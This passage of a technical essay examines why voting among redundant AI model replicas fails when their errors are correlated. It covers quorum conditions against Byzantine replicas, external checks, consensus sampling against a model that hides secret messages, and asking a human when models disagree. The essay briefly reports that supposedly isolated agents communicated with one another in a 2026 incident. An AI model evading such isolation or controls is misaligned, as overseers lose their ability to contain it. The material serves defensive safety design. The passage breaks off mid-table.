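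The averages combine two different effects. One program failed 10,469 tests, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting is very good at removing an outlier like this, but much less effective against a mistake that many programs share. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing the same 419 tests. In that case, the roughly 31% of teams that contain at least two of those 18 would fail all 419 tests, and almost all the other teams would have no failures. The average of 131 would then be roughly 31% of 419, and few teams, if any, would fail about 131 times.

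Voting did help, since the worst team failed 419 tests and the worst single program failed 10,469. But a designer who picks three programs at random still has nearly a one-in-three chance of getting a team that reliably accepts the same wrong answer.

### How much of the expected gain voting delivers

A single specification can't show how much voting helps in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then formed teams from the rest. For each team, they compared the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

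effectiveness = actual gain / gain expected under independence

An effectiveness of 1 means voting helps as much as it would if failures were independent, and 0 means it doesn't help at all.

A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a team of three and 91% for a team of five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for teams of three and 0.44 for teams of five. These figures imply that a team of five would have passed roughly 95% of the time if its programs had failed independently. When every program in a team came from the same model, effectiveness was only 0.27 for teams of three and 0.24 for teams of five.

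Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This is a concern for plant controllers, because replicas most need to catch one another's mistakes when conditions are unusual.

Replicas can also look more diverse than they are. The researchers read about 650 partly correct programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on the same faulty shortcut, using totals such as the size of a grid instead of examining how the values on the grid were arranged. A designer who saw only which tests each program failed might conclude that the programs had many independent faults.

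No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, while the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The researchers did not test the largest frontier models, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. The general result probably still applies, because a weaker replica can outvote a stronger one.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

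Replicas of a language-model agent make decisions while the system is running, and may share factual or reasoning errors as well as programming mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University and the other by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

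| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, gave the same wrong answers more often. Accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

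Random choice isn't an entirely fair comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even models with nothing in common would sometimes pick the same one. This makes no difference to a voter, which counts matching wrong answers the same way whatever caused the match.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined what such overlap does to a vote. Nine models from seven model families read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

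effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, four replicas would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent votes, and a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

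The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, at 71.8%. With the same error rates but independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

A unanimous vote was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, so unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. If the judges had been independent, that figure would have been 99.99%.

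People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable. Kohli found that the difficulty of the items explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty. The panel was also worth about two votes on a different task, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

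Part of this agreement may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of the seven, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. The researchers considered such cases exceptional, but the cases are a reason to check the answer key before concluding that nearly all the models made the same mistake.

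### When extra votes make decisions worse

In the Colombian test, the majority did worse than the best model. A majority can also do worse than an average replica, and *Odds Law* (2026) gives the mathematical condition. As the number of replicas grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability of a situation where each replica is more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose that in 95% of situations each replica is right with probability 0.99. In the other 5%, a misleading input lowers this to 0.3. Within each situation, the replicas err independently.

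| Replicas | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% |
| 3 | 96.1% |
| 5 | 95.8% |
| A very large number | 95.0% |

Three replicas do slightly better than one because they remove most of the random errors in ordinary situations. Adding more replicas removes few further errors, but it makes the majority increasingly likely to be wrong in misleading situations, where a single replica would be right 30% of the time.

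Correlation is less of a problem if shared causes make the replicas less accurate but never push them below even odds, because a majority vote among enough replicas will still be right. The number needed may be impractically large, though. By the effective-votes formula, a thousand replicas whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

### The Honest Quorum Problem

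Byzantine agreement protocols do not solve this problem. The four models in deVadoss and Artzt's car, which all mistake a person for a plastic bag, would pass every check that such a protocol makes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) generalizes this point. The paper calls a replica honest if it identifies itself correctly, replies on time and never casts conflicting votes, even if it is mistaken.

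In their example, an agent asks to give a service account, an identity that software uses to log in, permission to change a live system. The account previously had permission only to read. Several models review the request and approve it, although it breaks a rule that keeps two parts of the system separate. The argument has four steps:

1. Honest replicas can approve a wrong action. Each one receives the same request and the same evidence, makes the same mistake and signs a single vote. If there are enough of them to form a quorum, the protocol accepts the action. Agreement and progress both hold, so the protocol has done everything it promises.
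2. Counting votes can't reveal the mistake. Imagine two cases with exactly the same replicas, signatures and votes. The action is right in one and wrong in the other because of some fact that the votes do not record. Any rule that uses only the votes must make the same decision in both cases.
3. Adding clones does not lower the common-mode floor. Suppose a group of clones is large enough to form a quorum and some event makes all of them approve the same wrong action. The probability of a wrong approval is then at least the probability of that event, however many more clones the designer adds.
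4. A guarantee therefore needs something besides the votes. It could be a fixed rule that tests the action, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many honest replicas will make the same mistake.

The second step applies only if nothing limits the replicas' errors. In practice, replicas that have performed well on similar cases provide some evidence, which is why the fourth step includes a limit on shared mistakes. Votes can still have value under this argument, but how much depends on a measurement made outside the protocol.

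### Seven replicas with a quorum of five

He and Yu then calculate what quorum a system needs when honest replicas can be mistaken. Of the n replicas, at most f are Byzantine. Let e be the largest number of honest replicas that will approve the same wrong action, and u the largest number that will fail to approve a right one because they object, abstain or answer too late. The quorum q must meet three conditions.

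- Wrong actions can't pass: q > f + e
- Two conflicting actions can't both pass: 2q − n > f
- Right actions can pass even if the Byzantine replicas refuse to vote: q ≤ n − f − u

The second condition is the ordinary requirement for Byzantine agreement. It doesn't include e, because each honest replica votes only once and so can't help pass two conflicting actions.

With n = 7, f = 1 and a quorum of five, the second condition holds, since 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. But if four honest replicas have the same misconception, the Byzantine replica can vote with them, and the wrong action passes with five votes even though the other two replicas judged correctly.

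Raising the quorum to six prevents this attack, but if the Byzantine replica refuses to vote, all six others must approve every correct action. A single late or overcautious reply would then stop a necessary repair.

| Quorum | Honest replicas that can share a mistake without a wrong approval | Honest replicas that can fail to approve without blocking a right action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
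| 7 | 5 | The Byzantine replica can block every action alone |

A quorum of four is too low to meet the second condition.

An eighth replica can solve the problem if it doesn't share the misconception. A quorum of six then tolerates four mistaken replicas, one Byzantine replica and one honest abstention. But if the eighth replica is a clone of the mistaken four, the five mistaken votes and the Byzantine vote make six, and the wrong action passes again.

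A more cautious designer could treat every mistaken replica as Byzantine. The usual 3f + 1 rule would then require 3 × (1 + 4) + 1 = 16 replicas. He and Yu's conditions require only eight because they rely on honest replicas not casting conflicting votes.

The paper also illustrates the method with invented figures for two groups of seven replicas. A group of clones has e = 5 and u = 2, so no quorum works: it would have to be seven to keep out wrong actions but at most four to let right ones through. A group drawn from three model families has e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five meets all three conditions. The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show that mixing three families would reduce e from five to two.

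### Measuring how many replicas err together

The conditions are useful only if the designer knows e. The correlation between pairs of replicas, which the effective-votes formula uses, isn't enough to determine it. Consider two groups of four replicas in which each replica fails in 3% of cases and each pair fails together in 1%:

- In the first group, all four replicas fail together in 1% of cases, and each also fails alone in another 2%.
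- In the second group, each of the six possible pairs fails together in a different 1% of cases, and no replica ever fails alone or in a larger group.

If replicas that fail together give the same wrong answer, a quorum of three approves a wrong action in 1% of cases with the first group and never with the second, even though the two groups have identical individual and pairwise figures. A designer therefore has to record how many replicas approve the same wrong action in each test case, as well as how similar they are in pairs.

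He and Yu recommend estimating e and u from tasks with known answers, including tasks with poisoned evidence and ambiguous rules. The resulting limits on e and u hold only with a stated probability. If each limit holds 95% of the time, both hold together at least 90% of the time.

Rare shared mistakes are hard to measure this way. If no quorum approves a wrong action in 500 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that proposes 100 wrong actions a year would get one approved about every 20 months. He and Yu note that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of a failure rate of one in a million.

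The estimates also go out of date, so He and Yu suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days, and whenever a model, tool or source of evidence changes. Even then, an attacker who knows which models are voting can look for cases in which they are all wrong. An average over routine requests is a poor guide to how the models will handle requests chosen to mislead them.

### What diversity has been shown to buy

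The obvious response to the Honest Quorum argument is to make the replicas differ, so that fewer of them make the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues measured the effect of this most directly. The table shows how effective voting was in teams of three programs, depending on whether the programs shared a model, a programming language or a prompt style.

| What the designer varies | All three the same | At least two different |
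|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models does the most to keep replicas from making the same mistake. Telling the same model to reason step by step, or to be unconventional, makes very little difference. So an operator who gives three copies of one model different instructions, such as "be cautious" and "look for errors", should not expect them to behave like three separate reviewers.

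Effectiveness also depends on the choice of models. The best pair in the study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 in teams of three and 0.69 in teams of five. One pair of weaker models had negative effectiveness in teams of five, meaning that voting made them less reliable.

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether better models are more diverse, but they measured different things. In a programming study, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. Those models avoided simple mistakes that several weak models shared. In a multiple-choice study, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong. Those models had answered the easier questions correctly, so their remaining errors may have come from questions with an especially tempting wrong option. A designer can't assume that either pattern will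 hold for another task.

Testing every combination of models on every task would be expensive. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared failures from ordinary text. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers corrected for similarities due only to character frequency, then compared the results with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

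Shared failure was scored on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and about half that, 0.086, for the pairs with the least similar. Differences in meaning barely changed the score, which was 0.141 for the pairs whose responses had the most similar meanings and 0.139 for the pairs with the least similar. Two replicas that express different opinions about open questions may therefore be just as likely to share a factual error as two that agree.

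The result is a promising way to narrow down a list of candidate models. But it concerns pairs, and even the most different pairs shared more failures than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group chosen this way votes more accurately.

The value of different training data is less certain, because none of these experiments varied the data alone. Models from separate companies may have learned from much of the same text, and customers usually can't check. The operator of the cooling plant has more control over the training data. Training C and D on records from a hotter plant would fix the problem that no replica has seen a reading above 95 °C, but it would not help with a condition missing from both sets of records.

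The case for using different kinds of sensors comes mainly from incidents. In the STS-124 countdown, one faulty unit gave four healthy computers conflicting data. On the Airbus A330, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors were close enough together for the same airflow to distort both readings. Similarly, if replicas agree on one thermometer reading before they calculate and that reading is wrong, all of them will be wrong. A second kind of measurement, such as the temperature of the coolant as it leaves the vessel, could reveal the error. These incidents show that shared inputs are dangerous, but not how much a second kind of sensor helps.

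Replicas can also differ in method. For the pump, one could be a neural network and another a set of equations for heat flow, with a simpler controller without learned parts as a fallback. Changing the programming language or prompt is a weak test of this idea, because the models often used the same approach anyway. In one contest problem, many programs repeated a calculation step by step when a direct formula existed, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Requiring a different algorithm might have prevented this, but Nogueira and colleagues did not test that.

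Diversity also depends on isolating the replicas, because models that read one another's answers tend to conform. Designers can't assume that the isolation will hold. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another during the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

### A check from outside the vote

A check outside the vote tests a proposed action against something other than the replicas' outputs. For example, before an agent deletes a storage volume, a short program could check the storage system for servers still using the volume and for a recent backup. If a server is still using the volume, the program blocks the deletion even if every replica has approved it.

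*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) uses this kind of check in an experiment on operational records, such as whether a software feature is switched on. In an ordinary update, a model receives three earlier reports, some of which may be wrong, and has no access to the original record. In a verification step, a program reads the original record and writes down its value without the model's approval. If the model had to approve the correction, it could reject it in favour of the three reports.

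In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. A check that always recognised the correct answer would therefore add about 14 percentage points. This is an upper limit because no such check exists for most legal questions, though it is far easier to check something like whether a disk is full.

More sophisticated voting does not seem to be a substitute for independent judges. Kohli tried giving more weight to more accurate judges and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rate. Even with access to the correct answers, the established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

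A check can share a common-mode fault with the replicas. If the program that guards the pump reads the same faulty thermometer as the replicas, it will allow their mistake. A fixed rule covers only the conditions its author wrote down. The program that protects the storage volume would allow the deletion of an unused volume with a recent backup, even if the law required the company to keep the original.

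Random testing before deployment can also miss a shared mistake. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, each program had to pass 200 random tests before it could join a team. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of failing any of the 200, so most programs with the circle mistake would have passed. A test with three points nearly in a line, and a limit between the two possible radii, would have caught the mistake.

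## What to do when replicas disagree

A disagreement between replicas is a warning, which the voter doesn't get when every replica makes the same mistake. But the disagreement doesn't show what has gone wrong, or whether anything has. The best response depends on the cause, which is usually still unknown when the voter has to act.

### What a disagreement can mean

The simplest cause of disagreement is a fault in one replica. For example, replicas A, B and C might propose a pump speed of 60% while D proposes 10% because interference has flipped a bit in its memory. The voter can use the majority's figure and record the mismatch to help identify the faulty replica later.

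An unclear specification can make replicas disagree even when they all work properly. Suppose the designers asked for a temperature "close to 80 °C". At 84 °C, A and B leave the pump alone, while C and D speed it up. They will disagree in the same way every time the vessel reaches 84 °C. Someone has to rewrite the specification to resolve this, because the result of a vote would depend on how many replicas happen to have each interpretation.

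Replicas tend to propose widely different actions when an input is unfamiliar. If the designers trained the four replicas on different records, none of which went above 95 °C, the replicas might propose 20%, 45%, 70% and 100% at 97 °C. None of these proposals is very reliable, so the voter should choose a cautious action or call the operator.

Replicas may also disagree because several actions are equally good. For example, two replicas might propose restarting server 1 first, while two others propose starting with server 2. Either order works, so a fixed tie-break rule, such as choosing the lowest server number, is enough, and asking a person would waste time. But averaging the proposals can be dangerous. If two replicas propose steering a car left around an obstacle and two propose steering right, the average would send the car straight into it.

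A few tests help separate these cases. If D gives the normal answer when rerun on the same reading, the fault was probably temporary. If the same split returns whenever the temperature is near 84 °C, the specification is a more likely cause. Software can also check whether each replica would accept the others' proposals. If all accept both restart orders, the choice probably doesn't matter.

### Six rules

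Designers have to decide in advance what the voter does while the cause of a disagreement is unknown. In *Diversity and Adjudication*, Boiten (2015) uses "adjudication" to mean turning several outputs into one, and compares the mathematical properties of different rules for doing so. Suppose the pump is running at 55%, replicas A, B and C propose 60%, and D proposes 90%.

| Rule | Pump speed | Main weakness |
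|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | The majority may be wrong, or there may be none |
| Unanimity | No decision | One replica can block every action |
| Most cautious output | 90% | One replica can force the cautious action |
| Hold the last action | 55% | The last action goes out of date |
| Abstain | 100%, set by the pump's own timer | The system needs a safe state |
| Ask a person | 55% or 100% until the answer arrives | The answer may come too late |

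Majority and unanimity both need a second rule for cases where they produce no decision. If three replicas give three different answers, at least two are wrong, and Boiten points out that a voter that picks one would hide this. Returning an explicit error is safer because it can trigger one of the other rules. Boiten also describes a rule that suits fail-silent replicas well: ignore replicas that report their own failure, and return an answer only if all the others agree.

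A system can choose the most cautious output only if its designers can rank the outputs by caution. They can do this for pump speeds, but not for steering left or right.

Holding the last action works only for a limited time, and designers can calculate how long. Suppose the vessel is at 80 °C, must stay below 95 °C and can warm by at most 2 °C a second. It could reach the limit in 7.5 seconds. If full flow takes 3 seconds to stop the warming, the voter can hold the old speed for at most 4.5 seconds, and less if the designers want a margin.

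Requiring replicas to agree unanimously reduces wrong answers but leaves more cases without an answer. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured both effects with small neural networks that classified 10,000 handwritten digits. One network misclassified 1.6% of the digits and another, with a different structure, misclassified 0.42%. When an answer was accepted only if both networks agreed, the pair was wrong on 0.19% of the digits, less than half the better network's error rate, and gave no answer on 1.58%. If the networks' errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on less than 0.01% of the digits.

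Doran and Reif also tested a method that always gives an answer. Two versions of the better network agreed on a wrong answer for 21 digits and disagreed on 46. Doran and Reif added the two networks' scores for each possible digit and took the highest total, which gave 37 wrong answers. Adding scores can't change an answer that both networks rank first, so the method must have settled 30 of the 46 disagreements correctly and 16 wrongly. Abstaining on all 46 is therefore better only if a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as no answer. The ratio will be different for other tasks, but designers can measure it in the same way.

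### Four votes for a plastic bag

Majority voting works badly when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In deVadoss and Artzt's example, a car drives on because four of its five models classify an object as a plastic bag and only one classifies it as a person.

Suppose one in ten such objects is a person. Each model recognises a person 90% of the time and mistakes a bag for a person 1% of the time. If the models err independently, they split four to one for a bag in 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00045 of encounters with a person, and in 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ = 0.048 of encounters with a bag. After such a vote, the probability that the object is a person is

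(0.1 × 0.00045) / (0.1 × 0.00045 + 0.9 × 0.048) ≈ 0.001

The car should brake even though the majority is almost certainly right. If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as braking for a bag, braking is the better choice whenever the probability of a person is above about 1 in 10,000, and here it is about 1 in 1,000.

Shared errors strengthen the case for braking. Suppose that in 1% of encounters with a person, something like a white raincoat fools all four models that use cameras, and only the model that uses radar is right. After the same four-to-one vote, the probability that the object is a person is then about 2.4%.

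deVadoss and Artzt recognise part of the problem. They note that if three of five models must report a hazard, the car may miss one that only a specialised model can detect. They suggest requiring unanimity for the most sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. This helps only if driving on counts as an action that needs approval. They describe quorum rules as conservative because the system does nothing until enough models agree, but a moving car that does nothing keeps moving. A rule that needs three votes to brake would hit the person. A rule that needs all five votes to continue would stop.

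Braking can also cause a collision if the car behind is too close, and a single model that often mistakes bags for people would keep stopping the car. A milder response, such as slowing down while the models examine the next few images, greatly reduces these problems.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Asymmetric voting makes one action easier to trigger than its alternative, as in the earlier rules for switching the pump to full flow. The same figures apply to shutting down the plant if each of the four replicas again has a 1% chance of either error, independently of the others.

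Under a 2-out-of-4 rule, a false shutdown needs at least two false alarms at once:

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006

The probability of missing a danger is 0.000004, and a 3-out-of-4 rule swaps this figure with the probability of a false alarm. Dangers are much rarer than opportunities for false alarms, so the two rules have different effects despite their symmetry. Suppose the 1% chance of a false alarm applies to each day, while a real danger arises once a year.

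| Shutdown rule | False shutdowns | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-4 | 14 a year | One in 100 million years |
| 2-out-of-4 | One in 4.6 years | One in 250,000 years |
| 3-out-of-4 | One in 690 years | One in 1,700 years |

The choice of voting rule depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false shutdown. On these figures, 2-out-of-4 is better than 3-out-of-4 if a missed danger is more than 365 times as bad. Moving to 1-out-of-4 makes sense only if a missed danger is more than about 3.6 million times as bad.

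Common-mode faults reduce the differences between the rules, because requiring fewer votes doesn't help when no replica detects the danger. If a tenth of each replica's misses come from a cause that affects all four, the probability of missing a danger is about 0.001 under both the 1-out-of-4 and 2-out-of-4 rules, and about 0.0015 under 3-out-of-4.

Reactor protection is the standard use of asymmetric voting. A needless shutdown is far less dangerous than a missed one. Many nuclear plants have four separate channels that measure quantities such as pressure and neutron flux, and the system shuts the reactor down when two of them send a shutdown signal. When technicians take one channel out of service for testing, the other three use a 2-out-of-3 rule. In many designs, electromagnets hold up the control rods, so a loss of power drops the rods and stops the chain reaction, though the fuel still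 needs cooling.

Lowering the threshold for one action fails when no action is safe enough to take by mistake. On Qantas flight 72, pushing the nose down would have been the cautious response to a real stall, but the aircraft was not stalling, and the movement injured people. A car that stops whenever one model outputs a stop command may stop on a railway crossing. In such cases, designers have to make the replicas more accurate or find a less drastic action.

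### China Airlines flight 202

A 2020 aircraft landing in Taipei showed what can happen when a system treats every disagreement as a fault. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021) reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, like the one on Qantas flight 72. Each of its three primary flight control computers had two channels that ran asynchronously and compared their orders. If the orders differed too much, the computer shut down and another took over.

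At touchdown, the computers switched from the rules for controlling the aircraft in flight to those for the ground. The pilot was moving the rudder pedals at the time, and the two channels of the first computer calculated rudder orders that differed by more than the threshold, so the computer shut down. The second computer took over, but its channels also disagreed by too much and it shut down too, followed by the third.

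Within about four seconds of touchdown, the aircraft had lost three systems that help it stop: the wing panels that reduce lift, the engines' reverse thrust and the automatic brakes. The pilots noticed that the automatic brakes were off and pressed the brake pedals. The aircraft stopped 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway. ASN, an accident database that accepts contributions from users, lists 87 people on board, no injuries and no damage. The investigators warned that if the aircraft had touched down farther along the runway, or if the runway had been more slippery, it could have run off the end even if the pilots had braked fully as soon as they realised the automatic brakes had failed.

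Each comparison worked as its designers intended. Shutting down a computer whose channels disagree makes sense when the other two computers are unaffected. Here, the same conditions affected all three, so handing control to the next computer could not help. Engineers who later examined the first computer found no hardware fault. Like the accident on flight 72, the event was extremely rare. Airbus found no other triple failure at touchdown in 44.3 million flight hours on A330s and A340s with this type of rudder control.

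In *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021), the safety engineer Dewi Daniels attributes the incident to a Byzantine failure, pointing out that the paired channels disagreed because they had read different input values. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that Lamport's solution would have prevented the incident. Agreeing on inputs would address the difference in the pedal readings, but the channels would also have to agree on when to switch to the ground rules, because two channels that apply different rules to the same pedal position can still disagree.

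Another remedy is to limit the response to the function in dispute. The channels disagreed about the rudder, but the shutdowns also removed the braking aids. A design could give up computer control of the rudder and keep the other functions, or prevent the last working computer from shutting down over a brief mismatch. Either change would leave a computer with a real fault in partial control, and designers would have to weigh that risk against the risk of losing all three computers at once.

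EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025) describes a triple failure with the same cause, though it does not name the flight. It requires airlines to install a new standard of flight control computer on listed A330-941s, a newer version of the aircraft, by 8 October 2026.

### Acting only where models overlap

A system that can tolerate abstaining has better options than shutting down at every mismatch. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose a method that puts a mathematical limit on risk. It is meant to prevent harm that no inspection of an output could reveal, such as a secret message in an image or a deliberate weakness in a long program. It relies on how likely each model was to produce the output.

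The designer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The designer also sets R, the largest number of attempts. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each model would have produced exactly that output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k, and accept the output with the resulting probability.
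4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose three models (k = 3) choose a command for an overloaded group of servers. Two of them, A and B, are safe (s = 2), and an attacker controls the third, C.

| Command | A | B | C | Average of the lowest two | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.350 | 64% |
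| Restart a server | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.220 | 0.343 | 64% |
| Delete a volume | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.307 | 3% |

If the system used a randomly chosen model, it would delete a volume 31% of the time. With consensus sampling, C can still propose the deletion often, but the algorithm accepts it only 3% of the time because A and B would rarely propose it.

Over R attempts, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This guarantee follows from the table. In a single attempt, the probability of outputting a command is the average of its three probabilities multiplied by its chance of acceptance. That product equals the average of the lowest two probabilities, so it can't be higher than the average for A and B, whatever C does. A and B each have a 1% risk, so the limit for five attempts is 5%. The actual figure in this example is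 2.1%. The limit applies to any set of unsafe outputs, so the designer doesn't have to list them.

The abstention rate also has an exact formula. Let Z be the sum of the "lowest two" column, here 0.455. Each attempt produces an output with probability Z, so the algorithm abstains with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ

This is 54.5% for one attempt and 4.8% for five. More attempts mean fewer abstentions but a higher limit on risk.

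Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. To measure the overlap of two models, take the lower of their two probabilities for each output and add the results. For A and B, this gives 0.40 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.80. Kalai and colleagues show that with three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the abstention rate after R attempts is at most 0.9ᴿ. Guaranteeing a rate below 10% would then take 22 attempts, and the limit on risk would be 22 times the safe models' risk.

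Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, in an experiment they call a sanity check. Two sources drew ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The result is encouraging but weak evidence. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%, and the third source was easy to reject because it assigned its own image a probability of one.

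Too little overlap between models' outputs is the main obstacle to using the method for agents. Two safe models may each write a good 200-word plan that the other would almost never write word for word, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap in binary decisions and tightly specified outputs, so the method suits agents that choose from a fixed list of commands. For the pump, designers would have to group speeds into steps, or 61% and 62% would count as unrelated outputs. The method also needs each model's probabilities, which a hosted service may not provide. Since the guarantee covers one prompt at a time, the risk adds up over thousands of decisions.

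*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises the frequent abstentions and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. The method keeps a record of acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and uses it to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task. That record may help, but Kalai and colleagues prove that the best possible limit on risk for a method that never abstains is 1/Z times the average risk of the safest models. With Z = 0.455 this is about 2.2 times the average, but with Z = 0.001 it is 1,000 times, so abstaining is the more cautious choice when the safe models barely overlap.

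### Asking when plausible models differ

A system can ask a person instead of abstaining. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The program keeps many models of how the demonstrator chooses, and weights each by its initial plausibility and how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices.

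The program considers only plausible models. A model is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α = 0.2, the program keeps the first two models and drops the third, because its weight is below the required 0.2.

The program takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose the demonstrator is a pump operator. One model predicts that the operator will speed up the pump with probability 0.7 and leave it alone with probability 0.3, while another gives 0.5 to each. The program speeds up the pump with probability 0.5, leaves it alone with probability 0.3, and asks the operator with probability 0.2. If one model gives speeding up the pump a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the program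 always asks.

With s = 1 and a single attempt, consensus sampling uses the same lowest probabilities, but it abstains with the remaining probability, where the other method asks.

Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, and that the program asks for help less and less often. Both results apply even if the program can never start again after a mistake, as in a plant with only one reactor vessel. In a simulation, the program recommended restaurants to three demanding clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. No client left in any of 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each. The program asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or in about 4% of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation, which were about three-eighths of the total.

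The proof assumes that one of the program's models describes the demonstrator correctly. In the example, one of the program's roughly half a million models was exactly right. With four neural networks, there might not be a correct one, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a small group of replicas, although the rule may still be useful. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and others in which several learned imitators handed control to the demonstrator when they disagreed enough, which made the system more robust.

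Frequent brief requests for help can be a nuisance. Cohen and colleagues also describe work by Hoque and others in which the system starts asking for help when its estimated error rises above one threshold and stops when the error falls below a second, lower one. The system asks more questions in total, but groups them into fewer periods. Any such scheme also depends on how many questions people can answer well and on whether the system can wait safely.

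### Voting on a plan in parts

When replicas disagree about a whole plan but agree on most of its parts, voting on each part separately can produce a plan that most of them reject. Suppose an agent may delete a storage volume only if no server is using it and its backup is complete.

| Replica | Volume is unused | Backup is complete | Delete the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
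| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every replica reasons correctly from its own view of the facts. The voter deletes the volume if it counts votes on the two conditions and applies the rule to the results, but keeps the volume if it counts votes on the deletion itself. If the rule has a third condition, and each replica rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, every condition wins by two votes to one although no replica would delete the volume.

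Voting on the conditions isn't always worse. Suppose each replica judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, and all errors are independent.

| True situation | Deletes after a vote on conditions | Deletes after a vote on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 94.5% | 90.5% |
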